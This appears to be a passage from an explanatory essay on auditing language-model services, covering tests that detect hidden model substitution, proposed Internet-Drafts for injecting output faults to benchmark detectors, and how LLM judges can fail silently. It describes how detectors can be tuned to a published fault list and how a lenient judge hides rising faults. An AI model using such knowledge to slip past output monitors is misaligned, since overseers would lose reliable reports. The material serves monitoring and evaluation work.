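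Other tests ask questions that each model answers in a characteristic way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits and strings, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. A small trial run determines how many requests the audit needs. When 30% of requests went to another model, and the two models differed enough, the audit detected the substitution 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shortens the answers to such questions to a single token. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it often repeats the same wrong answer. They found that 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms were inconsistent with their references. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) used 250 requests per audit and clearly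 separated all 240 pairings of 16 models, though only when every request went to the wrong model.

These tests are less useful for finding accidental faults than their detection rates suggest. Zhang and colleagues leave out changes in temperature, decoding and reasoning effort because a reseller gains nothing from them, and the temperature adjustment in *API-TAIL* is meant to cancel such changes. A service with a wrong sampler setting could therefore pass. Both papers also assume that the router chooses independently for each request, an assumption that fails in the example of the 100 servers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts it samples.

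### A proposed list of output faults

An operator who monitors a service for wrong or harmful answers doesn't know how much the monitor misses, since undetected problems leave no record. Chip testers solve this by inserting faults from an agreed list. In August 2026, two Internet-Drafts by Madhava Gaikwad, an independent engineer, proposed doing the same for language-model services. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Both drafts are first versions that expire in February 2027, and neither has been adopted as a standard.

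*Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines a behaviour fault as a controlled, reversible change that shifts some measure of the service's output away from its normal level. The definition deliberately omits the cause, so most items on the list are failures rather than faults under the 2004 definitions.

| Fault class | What changes |
|---|---|
| Refusal shift | The share of requests that the service declines |
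| Groundedness degradation | The share of answers that the supplied documents don't support |
| Policy filter degradation | The share of answers that break a declared policy and get through anyway |
| Version-scoped degradation | Any of these, in one model version while the others stay normal |

Gaikwad separately lists a loss of consistency between answers to identical requests, because producing this fault requires changing the sampler's settings. Each fault also has a size and a profile over time, which can be to start at full strength, grow steadily, or come and go. Unlike a wire in a chip, which is either stuck or not, a refusal rate can rise by any amount, so a coverage figure for refusals is meaningful only if it states the size of the shift.

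*Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) sets out a procedure for testing a fault detector, including any language model that the detector uses to judge answers. In an isolated test environment, the tester freezes the detector's settings, sends a steady flow of requests and records the normal level and variation of each measure for at least five minutes. The tester then introduces one fault at a recorded time and checks that the measure has shifted by the intended amount, to within 10%. When the detector raises an alarm or the time limit runs out, the tester removes the fault, waits for everything to return to normal and starts again. The tester runs at least 20 trials for each combination of fault class, size, profile and request rate.

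For the refusal measures in the table, suppose the service normally declines 2% of requests and the fault raises this to 5%. All the results are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | Time from the start of the fault to the alarm, in trials with an alarm | Median of 4 minutes |
| Detection coverage | Share of trials with an alarm | 17 of 20, or 85% |
| Detection threshold magnitude | Smallest shift that reaches a chosen coverage | 3.5 points for 90% coverage |
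| False detection rate | Number of alarms in a period without faults | 2 in 40 hours |
| Boundary masking | Share of the shift that disappears before the detector can observe it | A filter removes 3 of 4 added points of policy violations, or 75% |

The tester finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the gap between a shift that the detector catches often enough and one that it doesn't. Gaikwad requires testers to publish the false detection rate with any latency or threshold, because a detector that raises alarms constantly would catch every fault immediately. They must also publish the number of missed faults, because a detector could catch a few faults quickly and miss the rest.

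Twenty trials are enough to identify a poor detector but not to certify a very good one. Detecting all 20 faults shows, with 95% confidence, only that coverage is above 86%. By the same arithmetic as for the probes, showing that it is above 99% would take 299 detections in a row. If the detector averages its measurements over five minutes, the time limit must be at least 100 minutes, so even 20 trials take over 33 hours if it misses every fault.

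### Trying the list on two faults

Suppose an update makes a service decline 5% of requests instead of 2%. The list includes this fault, and the procedure detects it well. If the normal rate is known precisely, the detector needs about 230 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That takes about four minutes at one request per second and nearly four hours at one per minute, which is why Gaikwad wants latency measured at several request rates.

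The result still depends on how the tester produces the refusals, although Gaikwad treats two faults as equivalent if they shift the measure by the same amount. One tester might replace 3% of the answers with "I can't help with that". Another might instruct the model to avoid certain questions, so that it changes the subject. If human readers count both as refusals, both faults have the same size. A detector that searches for stock phrases would catch the first and miss the second.

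Suppose a service's accuracy at arithmetic falls from 90% to 88%, but it declines no more requests than before, breaks no policy and has no supplied documents to contradict. None of the four classes covers this fault, even though giving a wrong answer to a plain question is one of the most common ways for a language model to fail. The list also omits the stray Thai words in Claude's English answers, so a detector could have 100% coverage of every class and miss both faults.

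Gaikwad calls the list extensible, and a tester could add a class for wrong arithmetic answers or one for unexpected characters, but only after thinking of the problem. Unexpected characters are easy to count. The arithmetic class needs questions with known answers, about 3,800 of them before and after if the tester uses new questions each time.

### Tuning detectors to the list

Critics may object that developers will build detectors for the listed faults and neglect the rest. Chip testing supports this worry, because tests that cover nearly all stuck-at faults still let defective chips into service. Tuning a detector to the list is also easier for language-model services than for chips. If a developer knows that testers inject refusals by inserting a fixed sentence, the detector only has to search for that sentence.

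The usual reply is that nobody can compare detectors without a shared list of faults. If one developer reports 95% coverage of refusals and another reports 90% coverage of unsupported claims, a customer can't tell which detector is better. With a shared list, even a flawed one, both developers would report coverage of the same faults.

Gaikwad's own rules weaken this reply. They allow comparisons only if the service, its settings, the requests and the request rate are all the same, and he does not intend the results to rank detectors across organisations. The drafts also set no pass mark. These limits leave developers less to gain from tuning, but they also rule out the market-wide comparison that would best justify the list. An operator can still use the list to compare two detectors on the same service, or to check whether a change of settings made a detector slower.

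On balance, a shared list is worth having for that purpose, provided that nobody treats it as complete. The best protection against tuning is to keep some faults secret from the developer. A tester could publish the four classes but also inject a few undisclosed faults, either of other kinds or of the same kinds produced by other means. A large gap between the results on published and secret faults would indicate tuning.

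### When the evaluator is broken

All these measurements rely on something that judges the answers, and it can fail too. Suppose 4% of a service's answers contain unsupported claims and a language model acting as judge catches three quarters of them, so the operator's dashboard displays 3%. An update then makes the judge more lenient. It now catches only half of these answers, but their true share has risen to 6%, so the dashboard still displays 3%.

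In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a measurement blind to a type of failure if its value looks the same as it would for a healthy system while the system is failing, and no other signal reveals the difference. Bajaj separates cases in which the operator could have installed a working check from those in which no available signal would have helped. The paper also cites a study of AI agents by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The accuracy score was correct but did not measure the loss of variety.

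Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented incidents. Of these, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 36 were failures of the evaluation itself. Their median time to discovery was 720 hours, compared with two hours for infrastructure failures. Bajaj defines evaluation failures as silent, so all five are silent by definition. Without them, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) were silent.

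These figures are rough. Bajaj labelled the incidents herself. A second engineer agreed on the class of all 20 incidents in a sample, but had only the class definitions to work from, so the agreement doesn't confirm which incidents were silent. The collection draws on court cases and press reports, which tend to cover serious harm, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which concerned conventional accounting software. The figures don't establish how often evaluators fail, but the cases show that an evaluator can go wrong for a month without anyone noticing.

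Gaikwad's procedure is a partial remedy, because injecting a known fault and waiting for the alarm tests the judge along with the rest of the detector. But the tester also has to confirm the size of the fault, and may use the same judge to do it. If the judge catches only half of the unsupported claims, a tester who wants to raise their rate by four percentage points will measure a rise of two, and may increase the fault until the measured rise is four. The true rise is then eight points, and the published result will understate by half the size of the fault that the detector caught.

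The procedure also can't detect a judge that breaks later, because Gaikwad rightly forbids injecting faults into a service with real users. Instead, the operator can regularly test the judge on a fixed set of human-labelled answers that no user sees. If the set had included 100 unsupported answers, the judge would have caught about 75 before the update and about 50 after it, although the dashboard showed no change. The test would still miss the judge's failure to catch any kind of unsupported claim that isn't in those 100 answers.
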